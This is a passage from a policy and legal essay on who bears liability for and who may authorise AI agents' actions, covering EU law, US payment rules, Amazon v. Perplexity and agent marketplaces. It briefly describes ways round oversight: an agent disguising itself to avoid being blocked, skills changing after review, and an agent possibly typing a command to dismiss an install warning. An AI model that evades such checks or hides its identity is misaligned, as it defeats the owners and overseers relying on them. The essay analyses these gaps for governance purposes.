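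Wang and colleagues suggest warning users when their "always allow" clicks have added up to a much wider grant of authority. A warning would help, but it gives users one more message to dismiss. Automatic expiry, as in Microsoft's access packages, is better because the person who wants to keep the authority has to renew it. An operator could also remove any permission an agent had not used for 30 days unless someone gave a reason to keep it.

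### What European law requires of human overseers

The law can change these incentives by making a party pay for harm it could have prevented. It can also weaken them by shifting the loss to whoever clicked "approve".

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many used for hiring and assessing credit. These rules would probably cover an agent that rejects job applicants, but normally not one that fetches invoices.

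The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it safely. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The provider must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

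The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who isn't allowed to refuse anything lacks that authority. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, gave companies more time to prepare. It moved the compliance date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI inside regulated products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties, according to the amended text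 reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2026), so Robb would have had no duty under these rules to supervise Muse.

These two articles set duties and leave compensation to other laws, so clicking "approve" does not change who bears a loss under them. The click could still become evidence of whether the deployer complied. It would help the deployer show that it had if the overseer was trained and had time to think, but would suggest that it had not if the overseer was untrained and had no power to refuse.

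### When the agent counts as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) governs compensation for some kinds of harm caused by defective products. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

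Suppose a home agent asks to remove duplicate files, the user agrees, and the agent deletes ten years of family photographs. The directive covers the destruction of data not used for work, so the user could bring a claim. The court would consider how much safety people could reasonably expect and which uses of the agent were foreseeable. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, so a manufacturer could hardly argue that a hurried approval was unforeseeable.

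The user's click could leave them bearing part of the loss, because a court may reduce or remove the manufacturer's liability if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. Approving a clear warning without reading it might count as fault, but the manufacturer would have a much weaker defence if the prompt never mentioned photographs. If a flatmate had clicked instead, the manufacturer would still owe the user the full amount, because a third party's act does not reduce its liability. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by stating in its terms that users approve at their own risk.

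The directive can make both the operator and the model developer pay. A company that sells an agent under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company trained the model. The model's developer can also be liable if a defect in the model made the agent defective, and the injured person may then claim the whole amount from either.

An operator can also become a manufacturer by substantially changing an agent without the original manufacturer's consent and then putting it into service. The change must alter the agent's performance or purpose in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create or increase a hazard. Giving a calendar agent the power to make payments might qualify, so an operator that approves such a request may take on a manufacturer's liability.

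Companies have reason to keep good records too. If an injured person presents a plausible claim and the company fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A log of exactly what the user saw and approved could help either side.

Many of the losses that agents cause fall outside the directive. It protects people but not companies, and it excludes business data, so PocketOS could not have used it to claim compensation for its database. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) stresses that the directive does not cover financial loss either, unless it results from an injury or other damage the directive lists. The journalist whose agent spent $31 on eggs would have to rely on contract law or other national rules.

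The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Italian MEP Brando Benifei discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back. Even the product liability directive may take effect unevenly, because each country must write it into national law. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*).

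### Contracts an agent makes in the United States

In the United States, an AI agent's purchase may bind the user even if the user never clicked anything. Under agency law, people must honour deals they authorised their agent to make. They must also honour deals within the agent's apparent authority, meaning deals that the person's own conduct gave the other side reason to believe the agent could make. These rules developed around human agents, and it is uncertain how far they extend to software.

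Electronic-contract law fills part of the gap. The Consumer Bankers Association, in *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), notes that almost every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The Act lets two programs form a contract for their owners even if no person knew about or reviewed what the programs did. So the journalist may have owed the shop for the eggs, even though he had only asked where to find cheap ones.

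A click on "approve" matters more between the user and the company that provides the agent than it does to the seller, who may have a valid contract without it. A user who approved one dozen eggs can hardly complain when they arrive, but if the agent ordered ten dozen, the record of that approval would support a complaint.

An approval should carry little weight if the provider misled the user. Participants at the association's 2025 symposium suggested that a company could break laws against deceptive practices if it presented an agent as working for the consumer while hiding the agent's ties to someone else.

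### When the user has lent the agent a bank login

A mistake can do more harm when an agent has access to a bank account. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits what consumers can lose to unauthorised electronic transfers. A customer who reports such a transfer within 60 days loses at most $500, and the bank has to prove that the customer authorised any transfer it refuses to refund.

These limits may not apply if the customer lent someone the means of access. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021) quotes an exception for transfers by a person to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, such as a card or login. If an agent is supposed to pay an $80 electricity bill but sends $8,000 to the wrong company, the customer might lose all $8,000 because they gave the agent the login. If a thief had stolen the login and sent the money, the customer could have lost no more than $500.

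This is the interpretation in a legal analysis on Mondaq, which concludes that the law presumes such a payment is authorised even if the agent went beyond what the consumer intended. The Consumer Bankers Association treats the question as open, asking whether giving a program access counts as providing an access device and what happens if an attacker takes over the agent. Customers can at least limit later losses by telling the bank they have withdrawn permission.

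Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may instead end up covering agents' mistakes, because Regulation E makes banks liable for incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones.

Credit cards offer somewhat better protection. Regulation Z limits the cardholder's loss from unauthorised use to $50, but not if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. An agent that overspent might well have had apparent authority. The cardholder can still dispute charges for goods they did not accept or the seller did not deliver as agreed. The major card networks also promise customers zero liability for unauthorised transactions, which is more than federal law requires.

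An agent looking for the cheapest way to pay might choose a newer method that lacks these protections, such as a stablecoin (a digital currency whose value is tied to an ordinary one). Changing the payment method should therefore require new approval, even if the price and seller stay the same.

A specific approval can give the user protection that a shared password doesn't. If an agent using ChatGPT Wallet spent more than the user had approved, the user would have a record of the limit and a good argument that they had never given the agent general access to the account. Under the harsher reading of Regulation E, someone who shared a password could end up worse off than a theft victim.

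### Terms that make the customer pay

Banks have started to act before the courts settle these questions. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase moved to stop outside agents from operating customers' accounts directly. Its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, argued that unrestricted access would endanger customers and the bank (Faridi, 2026, *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts*). The following month, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America warned customers that they could be liable for their agents' mistakes (Hindustan Times, 2026, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*).

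California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers, according to PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026). Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* explains that a bank's agreement cannot make customers bear more of an unauthorised loss than federal Regulation E allows. The customer's liability therefore depends less on the bank's terms than on whether the law treats the agent's payment as authorised. If it does, the customer may bear the loss regardless of the terms.

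Banks can reasonably object to refunding every mistake an agent makes. They can see that an agent sent $8,000 but not that the customer meant $80, and they would probably block most agents if they had to refund every mistake. But a bank that never has to pay has little reason to offer inexpensive controls, such as a separate login with a low spending limit.

A fairer rule would make each party pay for what it could control. Customers would cover payments they specifically approved. The company behind the agent would cover payments that departed from the approval, unless the bank had agreed to enforce a limit and failed.

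### An approver who can only say yes

Under most of these rules, clicking yes can become evidence against the person who did it. That is fair if the person had a real choice, but not if a company shows an employee a hundred prompts a day, expects a yes to nearly all of them, and produces the log as evidence after an accident. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", because a powerless operator can absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the passengers.

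The practitioner who had three hours to deliver work, and read none of the agent's requests, was close to this position. Reading them all could have meant missing the deadline. The employer set that deadline, and could also have reduced the agent's permissions or the number of prompts. If the employer can blame the practitioner for an accident, it has less reason to change any of these, which makes another accident more likely.

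European law gives some protection. The AI Act will require overseers of high-risk systems to have real authority, and a manufacturer cannot reduce what it owes an injured customer by arguing that someone else approved the agent's request. American payment rules may protect consumers less, because giving an agent access to an account could count as authorising its payments, however little the consumer understood about the agent.

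Approvers who never faced any consequences would have little reason to read requests. The company should pay for the loss from a mistaken approval, and the approver should answer to the company only for decisions they had the time and information to make differently. It also helps to check what happened to employees who refused requests. If they had to justify themselves to a manager and those who approved did not, the company has taught its staff to approve requests.

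### Who can prevent a loss most cheaply

Economists who study accident law often ask which party could have avoided the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Making that party pay for the harm gives it a reason to prevent the harm whenever prevention costs less.

The figures in this example are assumptions. One request in 1,000 causes a loss of $100,000, so the expected loss is $100 per request. An automated check costs $0.05 and stops 85% of the harmful requests. A human reviewer costs $15 and stops 60% of the harmful requests they see, including those the automated check missed.

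| Arrangement | Cost of checking | Expected loss that remains | Total per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | $0 | $100 | $100 |
| Human reviewer only | $15 | $40 | $55 |
| Automated check only | $0.05 | $15 | $15.05 |
| Both | $15.05 | $6 | $21.05 |

The automated check alone is the cheapest arrangement. Adding the human reviewer reduces the remaining loss from $15 to $6, a saving of $9, but costs $15. Human review becomes worthwhile only when the saving exceeds its cost:

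0.001 × loss × 0.15 × 0.60 > $15

This is true when the possible loss exceeds about $167,000. Without the automated check, human review would pay for itself above $25,000.

The result changes a great deal if the person and the software tend to miss the same requests. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught only 5.2% of the dangerous commands that auto mode missed. At that rate, human review would save about $0.78 per request and would be worth its cost only if the possible loss exceeded about $1.9 million. If the person caught nothing that the software missed, human review would never be worth adding.

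Human review pays off at a much lower threshold if the software sends people only the riskier requests. If one in 100 of those is harmful and the other assumptions stay the same, the threshold falls from $167,000 to about $17,000.

If each mistaken refusal wastes $20 of someone's time, an automated check that wrongly refuses 0.4% of harmless requests adds about $0.08 to the cost per request, more than the check itself costs. A person who wrongly refuses 3% adds about $0.60.

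These totals include everyone's losses, but each party will normally count only its own. If the operator bore a tenth of any loss and its customers bore the rest, the automated check would still save the operator $8.50 for five cents, so the operator would probably buy one even if no law required it. But it would not pay for human review until the total loss exceeded about $1.7 million, ten times the level at which review is worth its cost when everyone's losses are counted. Making the operator liable for the whole loss would remove that gap.

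Harm is often cheapest to prevent before a request reaches an approver. A developer can run an automated check for all its customers at a low cost per request. An operator can issue a read-only token once and block thousands of harmful actions. A user can state a limit in one sentence when assigning the task, and in tests by Yang and colleagues this made automated reviewers far more accurate. Having a tired employee review the hundredth prompt of the day costs more and catches fewer problems, so courts should be slow to shift the loss because that employee clicked "approve."

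The calculation works only for losses that have a price, and it is hard to put a price on a stranger arriving at Robb's house late at night. It also doesn't determine who has the right to decide. A bank could cheaply prevent many bad payments by refusing every agent, but that would not entitle it to decide how its customers manage their money.

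## Who has the right to grant or refuse the authority

Being good at judging requests does not give anyone the right to decide them. The philosopher David Estlund calls confusing the two the "expert/boss fallacy", and he answers the expert who claims to be in charge with "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. That is a good reason for a company to use the reviewer, but it gives Anthropic no authority over the company's database.

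Whoever has the right to decide can let someone with better judgment decide for them. The owner of a small firm, for example, might let an outside IT contractor rule on every request for wider access. The contractor's authority comes from the owner, who can take it back.

### Nobody can lend authority they do not hold

Under an old rule of property law, nobody can give what they do not have. Someone who buys a stolen bicycle in good faith usually does not become its owner. The same rule should apply to AI agents. A person who approves an agent's request can grant only the authority they hold, even if the software would accept anyone's approval.

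It is easiest to decide who can grant authority when an agent needs access only to a user's own files. The user can let the agent sort or delete her photographs, even if her decision is unwise.

Deciding who may grant an agent access to an employer's systems is harder, because employees have access themselves. IMDA's rule of thumb that users should not give agents permissions they lack would not stop an employee from sending an agent to records the employee may read. Agency law has traditionally been stricter: a delegate may not delegate without the consent of the person who appointed them. Under that rule, a clerk who may personally read customer records needs the employer's agreement before sending a substitute, so the employer can refuse access to the clerk's agent without withdrawing the clerk's own.

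A user can let an agent read a friend's messages for the user's own purposes, much as a confidential secretary might, but cannot license the agent, or the company running it, to use them for anything else, because the friend wrote them only for the user. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that passing it on against those norms can wrong them even if it was never secret. Suppose a friend writes about a divorce and mentions a dinner on Friday. The friend would hardly mind if the agent looked up the date of the dinner, but would mind a great deal if it mentioned the divorce in an email to six people about a shared holiday.

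When someone buys from a shop's website, the customer has the money, the delivery address and the reasons for buying, but the shop owns the servers. The customer can clearly authorise an agent to spend the money. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is about whether the customer can also authorise the agent to access the shop's website.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional agent called the Assistant. When someone asks the Assistant to shop on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

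Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out of the store. Perplexity launched anyway and left out the "user-agent string", a short text that would have identified the agent to Amazon and allowed Amazon to block it. The companies' dispute centred on this omission, according to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026). In its *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), a letter sent that October, Amazon told Perplexity to "stop disguising Comet as a Google Chrome browser".

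Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and California's equivalent law. Perplexity replied publicly that Amazon did not believe in customers' "right to hire labor", Customer Experience Dive reported. On this view, an agent is the customer's assistant, and a shop that admits the customer should also admit the assistant.

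On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. According to FindLaw's summary of her reasoning, Perplexity had entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's authorisation. In effect, she applied the overlap rule to the user and the service owner, so Amazon's refusal was enough to block access.

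Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision against a company that had messages sent on Facebook's site. She concluded that Amazon's warning letter had ended any right of access Perplexity could claim through its users, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. Perplexity objected that this reasoning would let any platform shut out other companies' agents, whatever the platform's customers wanted.

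Besides keeping the agents out, the order required Perplexity to destroy all the Amazon data its agents had obtained, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). Perplexity asked the court to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond to compensate it if the order proved wrong, but PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that Chesney refused for lack of information about the likely losses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

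The lawyer Kieran McCarthy criticised Chesney for not addressing what was new in the case. In McCarthy's *When Can Amazon Block an Agentic AI Service?* (2026), the important fact is that Comet was acting for the user and not merely collecting data.

### Why the appeals court ruled for Perplexity

On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges lifted the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion depends on what it means to "access" a computer. The Act punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had described access as entering a computer system or a part of it. Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person, and that the Assistant, "however advanced", is a tool. Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's, because every request came from the browser on the user's computer. He concluded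 that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, using the Assistant.

The judges distinguished *Power Ventures* because the earlier court had concentrated on authorisation and assumed access without much analysis. They also considered a case about a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to users. The Assistant did more than the extension, but Ropes & Gray (2026) explain that the two products shared the decisive feature that neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

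Smith also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read a truly ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. If using the Assistant on Amazon counted as hacking, ordinary shoppers could face criminal liability for helping Perplexity do it, and the court doubted that Congress had intended this. The Californian claim failed for the same reason as the federal one. California defines access more broadly, but liability under its law still depends on who gains access or causes it.

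Amazon's evidence of harm also failed to persuade the court. Amazon argued that the Assistant might choose a worse product or price, but the judges considered this harm abstract and expected shoppers to blame the agent they had chosen. They also found Amazon's evidence of security risks limited, and concluded that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

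Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court refused on 10 September.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had filed a brief in the case, called the result the right conclusion because users operate the tool. But the ruling did not establish that users hold the veto. Chesney had decided that Amazon's refusal outweighed the user's permission. The appeals court did not weigh the two, because it found that Perplexity had not accessed anything and so did not need to decide whose authorisation Perplexity lacked.

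### What the ruling leaves open

The judges stressed that their ruling was narrow. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They assessed only whether Amazon was likely to succeed, based on the evidence gathered so far, and sent the case back to the lower court.

The result could change if an agent runs on the developer's own servers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) warns that agents that do not use the customer's computer as a relay carry more legal risk. ChatGPT's cloud browser seems to belong in that group. The same customer could ask two agents to buy the same kettle, and one developer might be accused of hacking while the other was not. This distinction is a poor guide to who should decide, though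 it may be a fair reading of a law about entering computers. The customer's reasons for sending an agent and the shop's reasons for refusing it do not depend on which machine sends the request.

Amazon's own expert conceded that Perplexity's machines made no direct requests to Amazon, according to PPC Land. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If the allegation concerns how the Assistant reaches Amazon and proves correct, the August ruling could lose its factual basis.

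Contract law gives Amazon another way to refuse. A footnote in the opinion preserves the company's ability to regulate access through its terms of service. However, IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that Amazon's terms on agents apply to customers who use or enable them, not to outside companies such as Perplexity. The people most clearly in breach would be Amazon's own customers, whom it is unlikely to want to sue, although it could close their accounts.

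Ropes & Gray lists trespass and unfair competition as other possible claims. The firm also cites LinkedIn's earlier dispute with the data company hiQ as a warning. hiQ persuaded the Ninth Circuit that collecting public LinkedIn pages was not hacking, but a lower court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The dispute ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

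Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's article, warns that if every website could create legal barriers in its contract terms, people would have to check whether they had permission before each visit. He accepts that owners need to be able to keep out hostile traffic, but expects them to claim more power than they need.

### Grounds for a right to decide

In Amazon's case, consent and ownership lead to different answers about who has the right to decide. An employer's authority or a public mandate can also give someone that right. The table shows who can rely on each ground and how far it extends.

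| Ground | Who can rely on it | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | The user, for their own money, data and risks | Other people's property and information, or a choice the user did not understand |
| Ownership | The operator or service owner, for its own systems | What customers and staff do on anyone else's systems |
| Authority over work | An employer, for tasks and records at work | Employees' private accounts and messages |
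| Public mandate | A legislature, or a regulator acting under its laws | Powers the law did not give |

An employer has a strong claim to veto a workplace agent's requests because it usually owns the equipment and has authority over the work. The claim is weaker when an employee uses a company phone for both work and personal matters. The employer can insist that an agent manage the work calendar, but owning the phone would not entitle the employer to open messages the employee has sent to a doctor.

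Of these grounds, only a public mandate can bind people who never agreed to anything and own nothing involved. It can also settle a conflict between the other grounds. European legislators faced a dispute much like the one between Amazon and Perplexity, and they let the customer decide. Since 2018, European payment law has required banks to give outside companies access to a customer's payment account if the customer consents and a regulator has approved the company. The American judges had only a 1980s hacking law to work with. Interpreting the word "whoever" is an awkward way to decide who may send an agent into a shop, and the judges were probably right to keep their ruling narrow.

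### What entitles a developer to limit adults

A model developer has a weaker claim than any of these parties when it refuses to let an adult use their own account as they wish. The developer can point to the terms the user accepted, but few people read them, and rival companies may offer similar terms.

Ownership gives the developer a somewhat stronger claim. The developer runs the model, and nobody has to do every job a customer requests. A locksmith can decline to open a safe without claiming any right over its contents. This justifies refusing to help, but not preventing the customer from doing the job another way. Claude Code's hard denials mostly stay within that limit, since users can still run a blocked command themselves. The distinction matters less for a blind customer who relies on an agent to use a badly designed website, because they may have no other way to do the task if the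 agent refuses.

John Stuart Mill gave the usual answer in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that society may restrain adults against their will only to prevent harm to others. On that principle, a developer has good grounds to stop an agent from sending someone else's stolen login details to a stranger, but not to stop an adult from deleting their own photographs. The developer can warn the user, ask again and suggest a backup, but should then let the agent do as the user asked.

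Mill's exception for ignorance applies well to agents. He argued that if someone is about to cross a bridge they do not know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn them, a passer-by may pull them back, because they do not want to fall into the river. The reviewer in the billing case likewise protected the person's choice by blocking the administrative role, since the person had asked for read-only access.

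Critics of Mill have long argued that nearly every action affects somebody, so "harm to others" can justify almost any restriction. This problem is more serious when a company draws the line, because legislators who draw it badly can lose an election, and courts can review what they do. If the few companies with the most capable models all refused the same lawful task, the effect would be close to a law that nobody had voted for. A developer's list of outright refusals should therefore be short, public, and close to conduct that is already illegal, and disputed cases should be left to a legislature.

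### Speaking for people nobody asked

The harm principle protects outsiders without giving them a say. Some political theorists, including Robert Goodin, have explored the idea that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Taken literally, this would make most agents useless, because an inbox may hold messages from several hundred people, and no user will write to all of them before connecting an agent.

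Asking the few people with the most at stake is more practical than asking everyone affected. Matt Robb's agent, for instance, could have waited for him to check with any flatmates before it gave a buyer the address. For everyone else, general rules have to replace individual consent. For example, a legislature could forbid agents from sharing third parties' health details, and it wouldn't need to know who those people are.

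People could also state their refusal in advance. Website owners already do this with a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated visitors they want to keep out. But the file can't list an agent that has no name. As Manic (2026) explains in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, Amazon had no user agent to list for Muse, so it relied on its Conditions of Use instead. A label telling agents not to process a private message would have the same weakness, because it would work only if agents were designed to look for it and obey it.

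Organisations can speak for outsiders too. The groups that filed briefs in *Amazon v. Perplexity* included the American Civil Liberties Union, Mozilla, the National Retail Federation and the airlines' trade association. SCC Online's list includes no association of Amazon's small sellers, although those sellers could lose customers if agents skip sponsored listings. Such representation favours people who are already organised, but it is still useful for setting rules, provided the representatives can only object. A privacy group might reasonably ask for a ban on forwarding strangers' messages, but it could not consent to the forwarding on their behalf.

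### Why the right to refuse is wider

In all these cases, a person can grant authority only with a right over everything the agent would touch, or the agreement of whoever has that right, but can refuse it with a stake in only part of it. An employee cannot give an agent access to the payroll, but can keep it out of a private diary on a work laptop. The friend who wrote about the divorce can object to the forwarding without owning the inbox. The usual justification is that granting authority exposes other people to something new, while refusing it leaves them where they were.

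This justification is harder to defend when a service blocks agents to protect its own sales. Amazon began blocking Muse on 20 September 2026, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon argued that apps that buy things for customers should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions", in a statement it had also used against Perplexity. It compared agents to food delivery apps, which do not take orders for restaurants that don't want to take part.

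According to Constantin, Amazon complained that Meta had never told it Muse would enter the store, that Muse did not identify itself, and that Muse appeared to capture customers' login details. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords or payment methods. Amazon has a good reason to refuse if it is right about the logins, or if the agent concealed what it was.

Amazon also has commercial reasons. It earned roughly $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS, and agents bypass the adverts and sponsored listings. PPC Land reports that Amazon had also launched its own shopping chatbot, Rufus, and begun testing "Buy For Me", a feature that buys from other companies' websites without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Amazon denies that advertising is its main concern and says it wants to prevent a worse shopping experience. Perplexity gains from every sale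 its agent makes easier, so neither company is a neutral judge of what customers want.

A refusal can be legitimate even if its motive is selfish. A small bookshop could turn agents away because its owner likes to recommend books in person, and a customer who disliked this would lose very little by going elsewhere. A regular Amazon customer would lose more by leaving, because they have a paid membership, saved addresses and years of orders there. If all the largest shops refused outside agents, customers could use only agents that worked for the shops.

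Centuries ago, English common law required innkeepers to take in any traveller who could pay, unless they had a good reason to refuse, because a traveller at night might have nowhere else to sleep. Online shopping is less urgent than finding a bed, but there too, the more people depend on a service, the better its reasons for refusing them should be.

By that standard, Amazon should be free to exclude agents that hide their identity, mishandle passwords or overload its servers. But if an agent identifies itself, keeps the customer's details safe and does only what the customer could do by hand, lost advertising revenue is too weak a reason for a shop of Amazon's size to exclude it. Someone other than Amazon would have to judge whether its stated reasons were real, and a competition authority is better placed to do this than a court interpreting a hacking law.

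Perplexity should not decide this either. A developer that disguises its agent prevents the site's owner from refusing it, even for a good reason. Until a public body decides otherwise, the agent should respect the block and tell the customer, who can still place the order by hand. Amazon's refusal should apply only to its own servers, so the customer can still send the same agent to a rival shop.

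## Agent marketplaces

Agent marketplaces sell AI agents, or parts that give an existing agent new abilities. These parts include tools, such as one for searching a calendar or sending email, and skills, which are folders of written instructions for doing a job, sometimes with scripts the agent can run. Over a million skills were on offer in May 2026, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026).

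When a user installs a skill, the agent follows the skill's instructions with whatever access it already has. This hardly feels like granting authority, because the user only copies a folder. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) explain that the skill gains the authority to direct the agent, although the agent gains no new privileges. Suppose the billing agent can read invoices and send email. A skill for formatting reports would not add to those permissions, but a stranger's instructions would now influence how the agent used them.

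The people involved often know little about each other. A freelance programmer writes a skill, a marketplace lists it, a company's finance manager chooses it, and a clerk uses it with a model from another company. The programmer knows what the skill does but wants people to install it. The marketplace can read the skill's files but can't see the company's accounts. The manager knows the accounts but probably hasn't read the files. The clerk and the model developer may not know the skill is installed.

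### Who can refuse a listing or an installation

The table compares three marketplaces. ClawHub serves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. OpenAI's directory offers plugins for ChatGPT and Codex. A plugin can combine skills with a connection to the seller's tools. Microsoft's stores supply businesses with apps and agents for Teams and Microsoft 365.

| Moment | ClawHub | OpenAI's directory | Microsoft's stores |
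|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | ClawHub's scanners and moderators | OpenAI's review team | The company's administrator, for agents its staff build |
| Installation | ClawHub for malicious releases, otherwise the user | The user | The company's administrator |
| Update that asks for more | The same as at installation | OpenAI, through automated checks for tools and a new review for skills | The user for Teams apps, the administrator for agents staff build |

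OpenAI asks the most of sellers. According to its *Upload and submit your plugin*, sellers must verify their identity. Those whose plugins connect to outside tools must also supply a video, five test cases in which the plugin should work, and three in which it should not act. In OpenAI's example, a plugin for searching notes should not carry out a request to transfer $100. The review team can reject a plugin, and the seller can appeal.

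ClawHub lets anyone publish skills and relies mainly on automated scans to check them. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the scans assess whether a skill's power is "expected, disclosed, and proportionate". ClawHub reports a skill's power separately from its verdict on whether to install it, which is sensible because an honest skill can still have far more access than its job requires.

ClawHub is less strict at installation. OpenClaw's *Skills CLI* states that the software won't install malicious or blocked releases, but if the audit result is "review", it prints the findings and continues. Releases from official publishers skip the check. Users can also install some skills before ClawHub has finished scanning them. One listing, *Upgrade Openclaw* by the publisher Decentraliser, had a "suspicious" label beside its download button and a note that the tools it required were appropriate.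 Most users would struggle to decide from this whether to install the skill.

An organisation using OpenClaw can add an install policy that allows, warns about or blocks particular skills. After a warning, a person must type the skill's name to continue. Agents like OpenClaw can install skills by themselves, but OpenClaw does not let an automatic installation dismiss a warning. An agent that can run commands might still be able to enter the command a person would use. No command-line option overrides a block, so blocking is safer for any skill the organisation wants to keep out.

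In Microsoft's stores, the buyer's administrator reviews an agent's requested permissions and decides whether to grant them before deploying it, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Permission and privilege levels for apps and agents* (2025) describes a risk rating for each permission and an overall rating for each product. Employees can request an agent their administrator has blocked, through a process Microsoft updated in June 2026, but the administrator still decides. This division of work is good because the store can rate a permission once for every customer, while each company judges whether it needs the product.

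### Updates that ask for more

A seller could list a product with limited powers and expand them once people trust it. OpenAI used to prevent this by locking a tool's name and description after publication, according to a rule quoted in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. Any change required another review. Sellers disliked the wait. In *OpenAI needs a faster review funnel already approved apps*, one complained that they couldn't release a simple bug fix for an app that had been live for over two months.

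OpenAI has since loosened the rule. It now scans sellers' tools daily, and its *Remote MCP server review requirements* says a new tool becomes available once it passes automated checks. If a seller changes an existing tool's description, users keep the old description until the new one passes. A plugin for reading notes could therefore gain a tool for deleting them without another human review. Bug fixes should not wait two months, but OpenAI could still require a human reviewer to approve any new power to delete things.

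The scans also have a gap because the tool runs on the seller's server, where changes take effect before any scan. OpenAI keeps a copy of the tool's description but not its code. A tool called "search notes" could therefore start copying the notes elsewhere without any change to its description.

A skill can change without its author doing anything. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 skills and found 2,871 that relied on outside software. All but 41 of these left the version of at least one component open, so whoever maintains that component can change what the skill does.

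Browser extensions have faced the same problem for years. If an update to a Chrome extension adds a permission that triggers a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts, so not responding counts as a refusal, according to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*. Some permissions trigger no warning, and Chromium's *Extension Permissions* says Chrome tries to show as few warnings as it accurately can.

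Sellers can lose many users when users can veto an update's new permissions. Maddock's *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that asked for control over websites' access to features such as cookies, the microphone and the camera. The extension lost the 50,000 users within a few days, whereas it ordinarily lost about 700 a day. Some probably refused the request, and others may never have answered it. To avoid such losses, other sellers could decide to ask for every permission at the start. Google instead recommends optional permissions, which an extension requests when the user first needs the feature.

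Phones work similarly. Pirch and colleagues note that Android and iOS apps declare their permissions in advance, but users must grant them before an app can access the protected features or data. An app can therefore install an update even if the user still denies it access to the microphone.

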